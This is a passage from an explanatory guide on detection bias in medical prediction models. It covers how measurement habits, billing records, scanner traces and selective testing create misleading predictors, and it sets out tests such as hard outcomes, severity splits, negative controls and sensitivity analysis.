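Here the values were clearly more informative than the counts, and adding the counts raised the score by only 0.01, which could be noise. Yet the counts alone scored 0.76, which is 0.26 better than a coin toss, compared with 0.36 better for the combined model. The two groups of predictors overlap heavily because staff measure unstable patients more often. The comparison needs all three models because an overseer who saw only the score of 0.76 might wrongly conclude that the combined model depends on counts, and one who saw only the gain of 0.01 might wrongly conclude that counts carry no information.

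Neither study completed the last step of the procedure. Shi and colleagues tested their models on held-out patients from the same hospital. Agniel and colleagues pooled data from their two hospitals and warned that a good survival model based on such data might be useful only at those hospitals.

### Models that follow clinicians' orders

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models without measurements, using the billing records of 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A bill lists what the staff did, such as two blood cultures, a chest X-ray and a dose of aspirin, but contains no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The models received these charges up to the end of the first calendar day, along with demographic and admission details. The researchers compared their models with an earlier team's published models, which had used full medical records.

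| Outcome | AUC from bills | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The models built on bills performed almost as well as the published models, even with some disadvantages. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, they had only half an hour of charges, while the published models had a full 24 hours of data. But the two columns describe different patients, and the earlier team had tuned its models to two particular hospitals, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure what test results add. The full records also contain doctors' orders, and without a values-only model, the table doesn't show how much the published models depended on those orders.

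A bill also reflects more than a doctor's suspicion. If it includes a ventilator, the patient was already seriously ill, so the model could predict death from that charge without any special insight from the doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine which charges came from clinical judgment and which from routine.

They conclude from the results that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should do better than a model trained on clinicians' actions alone, because otherwise it may be repeating what the clinicians already think. They describe a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test. The result is normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high-risk because the doctor ordered the test. Doctors may then search for an illness that the model seems to have detected.

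The same model could be very useful to a hospital manager deciding how many nurses to schedule next week. For a staffing forecast, it doesn't matter whether the information came from patients' blood test results or from their doctors' concerns about them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend this kind of use.

### When the process is inside the image

The machine, its settings and any markers on the film all leave traces in an X-ray image, so a developer may not be able to remove these process variables by deleting columns.

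Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia but only 2% at the second. The first hospital then supplies about 94% of the pneumonia cases and 42% of the other images. A network that predicted pneumonia only from which hospital an image came from would get an AUC of 0.76.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems and found that a model's performance varied when they moved it between systems. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported a similar problem in hip images.

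Some models built during the pandemic to detect COVID-19 from X-rays also showed shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy but misleading pattern. The National Academies list *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), as an example. One likely cause was the way developers assembled their data. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, reports that most published papers took their images of people without COVID-19 from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. When the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could separate the two groups by telling adults' chests from small children's.

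Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose outcomes so implausible that successful prediction would be hard to mistake for a discovery. They trained networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The researchers had more than 25,000 images and rule out chance. They write that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", as quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Hill also told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could learn the year an X-ray was taken.

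The signal in those knee X-rays may come only partly from data collection. Differences between X-ray machines could reveal which clinic a person attended, and so perhaps something about the local diet. But a knee may also show a person's sex or weight, which could be related to drinking beer, and that would be ordinary confounding. The result shows how easily a network can predict an outcome indirectly, but not which information it used.

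A developer can adapt the three-model comparison to images by first predicting the outcome from the hospital, scanner and date, without the picture. The developer can then train a second network to identify the scanner from the picture, to test whether that information is available to the diagnostic model. A true values-only model usually can't be built for images, but testing on images from one scanner, one hospital and one period approximates it. If a pneumonia detector performs well on pooled images but badly when tested on each scanner's images separately, it probably relied on differences between scanners.

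This matters more now that developers build many products from the same large pretrained model. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents tools for finding shortcuts in medical images, warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to many later tasks. One of its examples is a detector of collapsed lungs that relies on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a detector works best on patients doctors have already diagnosed.

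### What Delphi-2M learned from gaps in the records

Recent models of whole medical histories show the same problem on a much larger scale. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Its design is similar to a chatbot's, but it takes a person's past diagnoses in order and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

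UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source covers every participant at all times. If someone's hospital records are missing, diagnoses that normally come from hospitals are likely to be missing too. Shmatko and colleagues report that Delphi-2M learned these patterns, "which reflect only the data-collection process". For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had some other hospital record. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection with 93% of diagnoses made in hospital, the predicted rate was eight times higher for people with any other hospital record.

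Part of the tenfold difference is probably real, because people who have been in hospital are often sicker, and a serious illness can lead to septicaemia. Shmatko and colleagues say that some of these associations may reflect real disease patterns, but others appear to be artefacts of incomplete data. One way to estimate how much of the difference is real would be to repeat the calculation only for people who have hospital, family-doctor and self-reported data. Any difference that remained could not come from a missing source, though it could still reflect closer examination in hospital.

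Recruitment also affected the recorded death rate. Most participants joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and all of them were alive when they joined, so the death rate in the data is zero before recruitment and jumps when people join. The researchers warn that an analysis can wrongly attribute this jump to unrelated facts that staff recorded at the same time.

The team also ran the new-site test by applying the model unchanged to 1.93 million people in Denmark. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a later period of the UK data. The model tended to predict the same diseases well in both countries (the correlation was 0.76). So most of what Delphi-2M learned is not specific to UK Biobank's gaps.

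The Danish result provides less evidence about detection. The Danish diagnoses come from a national register of hospital admissions, and in Denmark, as in Britain, a person in hospital for one illness is more likely to be diagnosed with another. A model could learn that pattern in one country and use it successfully in the other. Testing a model at a new site can reveal only its reliance on recording habits that differ between the two places.

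### Is it a fault to use these signals?

Some researchers think developers should deliberately use the collection process to make predictions. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 papers on how to do so. It uses "informative presence" to mean that the existence of a measurement is related to a patient's health, and "informative observation" to mean that its timing or frequency is. The most common method, used in 24 of the papers, is to add a variable that marks a missing test or summarises the measurements, for example by counting them. Sisk and colleagues recommend that health researchers consider these methods. They argue that such signals can make predictions more accurate, although anyone estimating the effect of a risk factor has to remove them.

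A simulation in Groenwold (2020), *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, shows why this can work, although the paper is mainly a warning. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with two traits that raised their risk of an illness. One was measurable, like cholesterol, and the other was never recorded. Doctors were less likely to test patients who were low on both, and about half of the patients went untested. A model that used the available cholesterol values and a marker for missing tests had an AUC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model that had everyone's cholesterol. Knowing who was untested improved prediction more than having the missing values did, because the doctors' testing decisions reflected what they knew about the unrecorded trait.

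Groenwold then kept the first model and changed the doctors' habits.

| Testing when the model is in use | AUC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as before | 0.699 | About zero |
| Everyone gets the test | 0.663 | 10 percentage points too high |
| A random half get the test | 0.541 | 2 percentage points too low |
| Nobody gets the test | 0.500 | 15 percentage points too low |

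In the second row, the AUC is the same as for the model that had everyone's cholesterol, so checking only the ranking would not reveal a problem. But the model had learned to associate having a test result with higher risk, because doctors tested the patients they worried about. When everyone had a result, it overestimated the risk for the group as a whole. An overseer should therefore also ask for a check of *calibration* at the new site, which compares the predicted risks with the observed rates.

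The simulation makes multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value from the other data, look safer than it is. With imputation, Groenwold's AUC stayed at 0.663 when a random half of the patients went untested, the same as with no missing data. This is probably because the imputation used the patients' outcomes, which nobody knows when a real patient needs a prediction. Groenwold advises developers to choose a method based on the testing habits they expect when the model is in use.

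Delphi-2M provides some recent evidence on how much a change in missing data reduces a model's performance in practice. In Britain, the model could use participants' smoking, drinking and body mass. The Danish registers had none of these, so the researchers treated them as missing for everyone, which resembles the last row of the simulation for those variables. The average AUC fell by only 0.02. Delphi-2M could still use long diagnostic histories, while Groenwold's model had a single predictor, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much performance a model with many predictors would lose. However, AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted rates were too high or too low in Denmark.

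The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Sisk and colleagues themselves warn that a signal from the collection process may fail in a new setting, that guidelines can change who gets measured, and that developers should regularly revalidate any model that uses such a signal. They consider the signal safe when the model stays in its original setting. That is reasonable for a forecast of next month's bed use in the same hospital, but much less so for a model sold to hundreds of hospitals or one meant to find patients whom doctors have overlooked.

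Testing habits can also change because people learn what the model uses. Groenwold suggests that an alert running in the background of a records system may leave testing as it was, while doctors can see from a printed score chart that a cholesterol test matters. Openness about the predictors can therefore make them less reliable. An overseer still needs to see the full list, but doesn't have to show it to every doctor.

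Even stable measurement habits can be unfair. After adjusting for severity of illness and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues found that staff took an average of 34.2 blood pressure readings from White patients in their first day of intensive care, 32.8 from Black patients and 32.4 from Hispanic patients. These gaps are small, but a model that predicts higher risk for patients who are measured more often will tend to underestimate the risk of those whom staff measure less often for the same illness.

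The argument against reading such signals as causes is stronger. Moving a blood test from 4 am to 4 pm wouldn't save a patient, and Agniel and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that a clinician wouldn't delay a test to improve someone's chances. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) describes a less obvious example, a comparison of two fluids for sepsis, albumin and crystalloids. Because albumin costs more, patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis, while among those on crystalloids only the most severe cases get one.

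Suppose that the fluids work equally well, and each goes to 100 mild cases, of whom 10 die, and 100 severe cases, of whom 40 die. If every albumin patient gets the code but only the severe crystalloid patients do, the coded death rates are 25% for albumin and 40% for crystalloids. Albumin appears to save lives, but a hospital that switched to it for this reason would pay more without preventing any deaths. A model could still use the choice of fluid quite successfully to predict death among coded patients, as long as the billing habits stayed the same.

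Sisk and colleagues recommend using these signals, but they consider only whether doctors measure predictors selectively, not whether the *outcome* is recorded selectively. In the hypothetical clinic, a developer who followed their advice would add the number of visits, which predicts only who gets a diagnosis. All three models in the comparison predict the same recorded outcome, so if that record depends on who looked, the developer needs a different outcome or a group of people who had an equal chance of diagnosis.

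## Compare outcomes and groups that are equally likely to be detected

Epidemiologists have long worked with outcomes that are more likely to be found in people who are examined more closely. For example, a drug that sends people back to the doctor can appear to cause conditions that the doctor then finds. To test for this, epidemiologists change the outcome or the people they compare so that detection is more equal. A predictor that only reflects closer examination should then give a different result from one that is related to the outcome itself.

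| Test | Result if detection is the cause | Result if the predictor is real |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the outcome with a hard one | The association disappears | The association remains |
| Split the cases by severity | The excess lies in mild or early cases | The excess extends to severe cases |
| Compare the share of positive tests with the number of tests | More tests, but no higher share positive | A higher share positive |
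| Compare only people examined equally | The association disappears | The association remains |
| Negative control outcome | The predictor also "predicts" an unrelated condition that doctors find in the same way | No association with the unrelated condition |
| Negative control exposure | An irrelevant variable that goes with the same examinations predicts the outcome too | The irrelevant variable predicts nothing |

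If a predictor reflects both data collection and the outcome, its results will fall between the two columns. Each test can also mislead in a different way, so it is better to run more than one.

### Replace the outcome with a hard one

The developer refits the model on the same people and predictors, but with a hard outcome such as death in place of the diagnosis. This is the test suggested earlier for the stroke model's odd predictors.

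Thyroid cancer in South Korea is a well-documented case of diagnoses rising while deaths stayed about level. The rate of new diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. The national screening programme didn't cover this cancer, but clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the neck, and many people without symptoms had one. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used insurance and death records for all adults in the country in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. New diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 adults in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, while deaths from the disease stayed between 300 and 400 a year, or about 1 per 100,000.

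A model trained on those diagnoses would have learned that wealth predicts thyroid cancer.

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had thyroid screening, mid-2010 to mid-2012 | 11.5% | 24.4% | 2.1 |
| New diagnoses per 100,000 in 2012 | 84.8 | 148.3 | 1.7 |
| Deaths from thyroid cancer per 100,000 a year, 2011 to 2015 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Richer people had more screening and more diagnoses, but fewer of them died of the disease. Better treatment could in principle explain this, but only if rich patients' risk of death after diagnosis were roughly 60% lower than poor patients'. That seems like a large difference, given that about 93% of new patients had surgery and that surgery rates followed the same income pattern as diagnoses.

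The later fall in diagnoses also suggests that detection was responsible. In 2014, some Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening, and the press covered their criticism. Between 2012 and 2015, the rate of new diagnoses fell by half among the richest fifth and by 40% among the poorest. A change in the disease itself is unlikely to have happened so quickly, or to have been largest among the people who were screened most.

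Variables other than income could also mislead a model here. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that Korean women often have a thyroid scan when they go for breast cancer screening, so a recent mammogram could easily become a predictor of thyroid cancer. The problem extends beyond Korea. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) describe thyroid and breast cancer as "surveillance-sensitive" and warn that their recorded rates are inflated in affluent communities.

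Hard outcomes can also show whether a *predictor* reflects detection. Many medical models estimate how sick patients are from their recorded illnesses. In *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013) checked this practice using the 2007 records of 5.15 million patients in 306 regions, all covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They measured how closely doctors in each region watched their patients by counting visits in the last six months of life, when the severity of illness should differ little between regions. The regional average ranged from 10 to 59 visits per patient.

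Regions with more visits recorded more illness. Visit rates accounted for 46% to 53% of the regional variation in three standard measures of diagnosed illness, but for none of the variation in death rates, after adjustment for age, sex and race. If patients in the high-visit regions had been as sick as their records indicated, their death rates should have been higher.

A model that treats recorded illness as an accurate measure of actual illness will misjudge differences between regions. Wennberg and colleagues compared the fifth of regions with the fewest visits to the fifth with the most, which had 2.4 times as many. The death rates were almost the same, at 51.0 per 1,000 in the low-visit regions and 50.0 in the high-visit regions. After a standard adjustment for recorded illness, the rates were 56.3 and 46.4, so more visits appeared to prevent deaths. When the researchers removed the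 part of the illness score that visits could explain before adjusting, the gap nearly disappeared.

An earlier study of Medicare patients who moved makes it less likely that patients in high-visit regions really were sicker and that the extra visits kept them alive. Patients who moved to regions with more intensive care had more visits and tests, and accumulated more diagnoses, than those who moved to regions with less, but the two groups died at similar rates over three years. Unless sicker people had chosen the regions with more intensive care, the extra diagnoses came from their new doctors.

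The same objection is harder to dismiss where treatment is known to differ, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Death rates also don't measure disease that doesn't kill. The Korean death rates are strong evidence that rich people didn't have more *dangerous* thyroid cancer, but we can't tell from them whether rich people had more harmless tumours, so a developer whose target includes mild disease needs another test.

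The recorded cause of death can also depend on detection. A doctor filling in a death certificate may be more likely to name a cancer that is already in the patient's file. Counting deaths from all causes avoids this problem, and *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) ranks these deaths as the outcome least prone to detection bias. But if a cancer kills one person in 100,000 a year, any effect on deaths from it would be too small to see among all the other deaths.

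Deaths per diagnosed patient are not a hard outcome, because they depend on how many people are diagnosed. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 10 of them die, a death rate of 10%. If doctors also diagnose 900 people with harmless tumours, the death rate among patients falls to 1%, even though the same 10 people die.

*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of rate for 434,228 Korean patients. Thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years fell from 1.94 among patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. The researchers suggest that doctors may have begun to overlook high-risk patients. But new diagnoses fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015, which would raise the rate about 1.8-fold even if the number of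 deaths stayed the same.

The actual rise was about 3.6-fold, so something else contributed. Because follow-up ended in 2019, patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for only the first year or two after diagnosis, when the most aggressive cancers kill. Missed high-risk patients could also explain some of the rise. The death rate in the whole population, diagnosed or not, is a safer guide, and earlier Korean studies found that it kept falling after diagnoses dropped.

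### See whether the excess lies in mild cases

People with severe disease usually reach a doctor even without screening, so closer examination should add mostly mild or early cases. To check whether a predictor reflects closer examination, a developer can fit the model separately to mild and severe cases and compare the predictor's coefficients.

*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients from 1999, 2005 and 2008. New diagnoses rose 6.4-fold between 1999 and 2008, and tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase. The rate of tumours under 10 mm found by screening rose from 0.27 to 15.00 per 100,000 people, while the rate of tumours of 30 mm or more that doctors found by investigating symptoms didn't change (difference 0.00, 95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.27).

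Cancer stage was harder to interpret. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased, but "regional" cancers, which have grown into nearby tissue or reached nearby lymph nodes, rose 8.1-fold, more than the 6.7-fold rise in cancers confined to the thyroid. More than a fifth of tumours under 10 mm had already reached a lymph node, so scans that find tiny tumours also find regional cancers. An analyst who counted regional cancers as severe would have concluded that the epidemic was real, even though more scanning could also produce this rise.

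Even among patients who came with symptoms, nearly all the increase was in tumours under 20 mm, and the median size fell from 20 mm to 9 mm. These patients had not been screened, but the rise could still come from increased detection. Doctors had probably started to scan people with minor complaints and were finding tumours that had nothing to do with those complaints.

The severity test doesn't always point to better detection as the explanation. Another research team found that both small and large thyroid tumours became substantially more common in the United States between 1983 and 2006, and concluded that better detection couldn't fully explain the rise. An Australian study also found increases in both early-stage and advanced cancers. Park and colleagues cite both studies to explain why some researchers doubted that overdiagnosis was the main cause.

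A real predictor can fail this test if it raises the risk of mild disease only. Early treatment can also leave the closely examined group with few severe cases even if its true risk is high, because doctors who find a dangerous tumour at 10 mm may remove it before it reaches 30 mm. More thorough scanning can move patients into a higher recorded stage by finding small spots of spread that doctors would once have missed. Deaths, and tumour size when a patient first sees a doctor about symptoms, are harder to distort in this way.

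### Compare positive results with the number of tests

If one group has more diagnoses only because doctors tested more of its members, the share of tests that come back positive should be no higher in that group. This comparison can distinguish the two hypothetical clinics, whose records of visits and diagnoses were identical, if both use a perfect test and neither chooses patients for testing because doctors suspect they have the disease.

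| | Frequent visitors | Rare visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases at both clinics | 200 | 50 |
| Tests at the clinic that misses cases | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Share positive | 5% | 5% |
| Tests at the clinic that misses nobody | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share positive | 4% | 1% |

In the first clinic, frequent visitors had four times as many tests and the same share came back positive, so testing explains the whole difference. In the second, both groups were tested equally and the difference is real. An overseer needs only one extra column, the number of tests, to tell the two clinics apart. The number of tests is less useful without their results. *Thyroid fine-needle aspiration biopsy positively correlates with increased diagnosis of thyroid cancer* found that thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea rose along with needle biopsies, but this would happen whether doctors were searching harder or seeing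 more suspicious lumps.

The comparison becomes misleading when doctors test the two groups for different reasons. If the first clinic tested rare visitors only when doctors suspected a case, it might find the same 50 cases with 250 tests. Then 20% of the rare visitors tested would be positive, and frequent visitors would seem to have a quarter of the rare visitors' risk.

The same thing can happen over time. Suppose health officials test 1,000 people with symptoms and 10% are positive. A month later they test another 1,000 people with symptoms, plus 1,000 without, whose infection rate is usually a tenth as high. If infection has doubled in both groups, officials will find 220 cases in 2,000 tests, or 11%. The share positive has barely risen because the added tests went to people at lower risk. If officials compared only people with symptoms, they would see the share double from 10% to 20%.

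### Compare people whom doctors examined equally

Trying to solve the problem by leaving out everyone whom doctors didn't examine can go wrong, as a dispute in the 1970s over the hormone oestrogen shows.

Many women took oestrogen for symptoms of menopause, and several studies had linked it to endometrial cancer, a cancer of the womb lining. These were case-control studies, which start with people who have a disease (cases) and people who don't (controls) and compare how many in each group took the drug. The result is an *odds ratio*, the odds of having taken the drug among cases divided by the odds among controls. For a rare disease, it is close to the risk ratio.

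Horwitz and Feinstein (1978), in *Alternative analytic methods for case-control studies of estrogens and endometrial cancer*, argued that detection bias had inflated the association between oestrogen and endometrial cancer. Oestrogen can make the womb bleed. A woman who bleeds after menopause is usually examined, and the doctor may find a small cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. With conventional controls, Horwitz and Feinstein got an odds ratio of about 12. It fell to 1.7 when they took both cases and controls from women who had undergone a procedure that supplies tissue from the womb, so that everyone had had a chance of diagnosis.

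Hutchison and Rothman replied in the same year that this choice of controls had created a new bias, and Greenland and Neutra (1981) made the same objection in *An analysis of detection bias and proposed corrections*. Controls should show how common oestrogen use is among the women from whom the cases came. But oestrogen also causes harmless bleeding, which leads to an examination too, so women who were examined and found healthy are far more likely to use oestrogen than healthy women in general. This raises the odds of oestrogen use among the controls, which are the denominator of the odds ratio, and so lowers the ratio even if oestrogen really causes cancer.

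Whether this is a correction or a new error depends on how the cases came to light. Some hypothetical counts make this clear.

| | Took oestrogen | Did not | Odds of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with diagnosed cancer | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| All women without a cancer diagnosis | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Women without a diagnosis whom doctors examined for bleeding | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |

With ordinary controls the odds ratio is 4 (4 divided by 1). With examined controls it is 1 (4 divided by 4).

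Suppose first that Horwitz and Feinstein were right that oestrogen is harmless, and that 200 users and 200 non-users have a cancer that causes no symptoms. Doctors examine 20% of the users and 5% of the non-users because of bleeding that the cancer didn't cause, so they find 40 cancers among users and 10 among non-users. The true ratio is 1, and using examined controls gives that ratio.

Now suppose that endometrial cancers bleed on their own, and that oestrogen quadruples the risk. Forty users and 10 non-users develop cancer, and doctors find every case. Doctors would have diagnosed these women even if the drug caused no bleeding, so bleeding from the drug adds no users to the cases, but it does add users to the examined controls. Using the examined controls gives a ratio of 1 instead of the true ratio of 4.

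The table is the same in both situations, so telling them apart requires other evidence about how many endometrial cancers never cause symptoms. Hutchison and Rothman thought that nearly all of them eventually cause bleeding and come to a doctor's attention. Horwitz and colleagues later found some undiagnosed cases at autopsy. But for detection alone to produce a ratio of 12, doctors would have had to miss at least 11 of every 12 cancers in women who didn't take oestrogen.

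The Postmenopausal Estrogen/Progestin Interventions trial (1996) avoided the dilemma by sampling every woman's womb lining each year, whether or not she had bled. It randomly assigned women to different hormones or a placebo. After three years, 62% of the women on oestrogen alone had developed an overgrowth of the lining, which can progress to cancer, compared with 2% on placebo. So the drug had a large effect on the womb lining, and the odds ratio of 1.7 probably greatly understated the danger. Detection bias may still account for part of the ratio of 12.

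Researchers still use examined controls successfully in some fields. In the *test-negative design*, common in vaccine studies, they take people tested because of a cough or fever, and compare how many were vaccinated among those who tested positive and those who tested negative. This works if the vaccine doesn't change how often people get coughs from other infections. A similar comparison fails for oestrogen, because oestrogen causes the symptom that brought healthy women in for an examination. An overseer offered a comparison of "equally examined" people should therefore ask whether the predictor leads to examinations in people without the condition.

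### Data that contain only tested people

The mistake with the oestrogen controls is *collider bias*, which also made a harmless marker look protective among tested patients. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, in these cases whether a patient was examined or tested.

Many early studies of COVID-19 risk factors had this problem. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) warned that they used only hospital patients, people who had been tested, or volunteers. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* recounts that health workers seemed to be protected against severe disease in the early testing data. Hospitals tested people who were very ill, while health workers had frequent tests because of their exposure. The counts below are invented but follow the same pattern.

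| | Health workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe cases, all tested | 100 | 100 |
| Mild cases tested | 720 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of tested cases that were severe | 12% | 53% |

One infected person in ten became severely ill in both groups. Among those tested, however, health workers appear to have less than a quarter of the risk, because their mild cases entered the data and other people's mostly didn't. If the analyst divided severe cases by all infected people, or by everyone in each occupation, untested mild cases would no longer distort the comparison. (A comparison by occupation would still reflect health workers' greater exposure to the virus.)

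Selection may also have produced other COVID-19 findings. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* gives the association between smoking and a lower risk of infection as a possible example. It also says that only about 15% of cases were severe enough to need hospital care, so a study of hospital patients left out most infected people. According to *Investigation of potential collider bias*, most of the evidence on air pollution and severe COVID-19 came from people who had tested positive or were in hospital.

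A predictor that arises this way can still be accurate for the people in the data. Among patients tested under those early rules, being a health worker was associated with milder illness, so a model could have used it to predict severity in those patients. Using that model to decide which staff needed protection would have been dangerous, and its predictions would have become wrong even for tested patients once everyone could get a test.

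Restricting the data to examined people is safest when they were selected by a fixed schedule or a lottery. If selection depended on their symptoms or on the predictor, the restriction may introduce a larger bias than the one it was meant to remove.

### Use negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome or exposure that should show no association unless bias is present. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. They borrowed the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient to check that nothing happens.

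To use a negative control *outcome*, the developer keeps the predictor and replaces the outcome with a condition that the predictor can't plausibly affect. If frequent clinic visits are associated with more recorded strokes and equally with more recorded harmless skin growths, the visits are probably a sign of closer examination. To use a negative control *exposure*, the developer keeps the outcome and replaces the predictor with one that is irrelevant to the outcome but associated with the same amount of examination. Colon screening in the stroke model happens to be a control of this kind.

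A negative control outcome has to be detected in the same way as the outcome it stands in for. Núñez and Matthews show that studies often get this wrong. One study reported more diabetes in people who started taking statins, which lower cholesterol. These patients may have had more appointments, and so more blood tests that could reveal diabetes. The study used peptic ulcers as its negative control outcome. But people with ulcers usually go to the doctor because of pain or bleeding, while diabetes often has no symptoms and turns up in routine tests. Ulcers are therefore a poor control for diabetes that only a blood test would find, though they are a reasonable one for diabetes with symptoms.

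A study of people with kidney disease had a worse mismatch between its outcome and its control. Patients who stayed on a drug that raises blood potassium had more recorded episodes of high potassium, perhaps partly because doctors tested them more often. The study used broken bones as the control. But a broken bone hurts enough to send almost anyone to hospital, however often their doctor orders blood tests, so broken bones would have shown no association with the drug even if detection bias were severe. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another blood measurement instead, such as cholesterol or liver function, which doctors would probably test in the same patients.

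*Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* recommends fractures as a control outcome for a study of acute pancreatitis after COVID-19 vaccination, where overstretched hospitals might have delayed diagnoses. Both conditions cause severe symptoms and need hospital care, so a shortage of beds should affect them similarly.

If no other condition is suitable for comparison, the same outcome may work at a time when the predictor can't affect it, because it is detected in the same way. For example, a COVID-19 vaccine can't protect anyone in the first days after the injection, before the body has made antibodies. If vaccinated people already have fewer recorded infections in that period, the difference comes from something else, such as how readily they report symptoms or get tested.

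The approach also works outside medicine. In Chicago's restaurant data, an analyst could check whether a visit from a strict inspector predicts later citations for failing to display a licence. A missing licence has little to do with dirty kitchens, but an inspector still has to notice and record it. A strong association would suggest that the predictor reflects inspectors' habits, although badly run restaurants may well be careless about both hygiene and paperwork.

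That last possibility matters especially for a predictive model. An epidemiologist who wants to know whether a drug causes a disease has to worry about both confounding and detection, and a negative control can reveal either. Someone overseeing a predictive model usually doesn't mind confounding, because a confounded predictor still predicts the target. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study in which older people who had a flu vaccine were less likely to go to hospital or die. The association was almost the same before the flu season, when the vaccine couldn't have been responsible. The most likely explanation is that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. So the study overstated the vaccine's benefit, but vaccination still predicted who would stay out of hospital.

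An association with the negative control therefore doesn't show by itself that detection is the cause. The evidence for detection is more convincing if the association is strong for conditions that doctors find by looking for them and weak for hard outcomes, since confounding by general health would tend to affect both. Núñez and Matthews caution that severe outcomes can be *more* confounded than mild ones, which is another reason to look at several outcomes.

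A null result can also mislead, because the control may share only part of the detection route or two biases may cancel out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) also point out this weakness in *Negative controls*. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) add in *Negative controls and how to use them* that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that hide an association. For those biases, a developer can use a positive control, which is a predictor already known to be associated with the outcome. For example, if age had no association with stroke in a hospital's records, the hospital would most likely be missing strokes in older patients.

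Researchers seldom explain why their control should work. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers gave reasons for thinking that the control shared the bias in question, and 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias. Before seeing any results, an overseer can ask the developer to name the type of bias, explain why the control should share it, and state what will count as no association. If the control is rare, a risk ratio of 1.1 may come with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.0, which is compatible with no detection bias but also with enough to double the number of recorded cases.

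## Calculate how much of an association detection could explain

Negative controls and the other comparisons need extra information, such as a second outcome or a count of tests, which many data sets lack. A developer can still assume plausible detection probabilities and calculate the true association they imply. This *sensitivity analysis* shows how strong the detection bias would have to be to change the conclusion, though it doesn't measure the actual bias.

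### Divide the observed ratio by the detection ratio

Since recorded risk is true risk times detection probability when there are no false positives, dividing one group's recorded risk by another's gives a simple rule:

observed risk ratio = true risk ratio × detection ratio

The detection ratio is the detection probability among people with the predictor, divided by the detection probability among people without it. In the hypothetical clinic, the observed ratio and the detection ratio were both 4, so the true ratio was 1.

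The rule is exact for risk ratios when the predictor is recorded accurately. It is approximate for odds ratios and for predictors that are incomplete records of past events, and in both cases it is most accurate when the outcome is rare.

The detection ratio has a maximum because doctors can't find more than 100% of cases. If they find 40% of the cases among people without the predictor, the ratio can be at most 100/40, or 2.5, so detection alone can't produce an observed ratio of 3. The same reasoning applied to the oestrogen studies.

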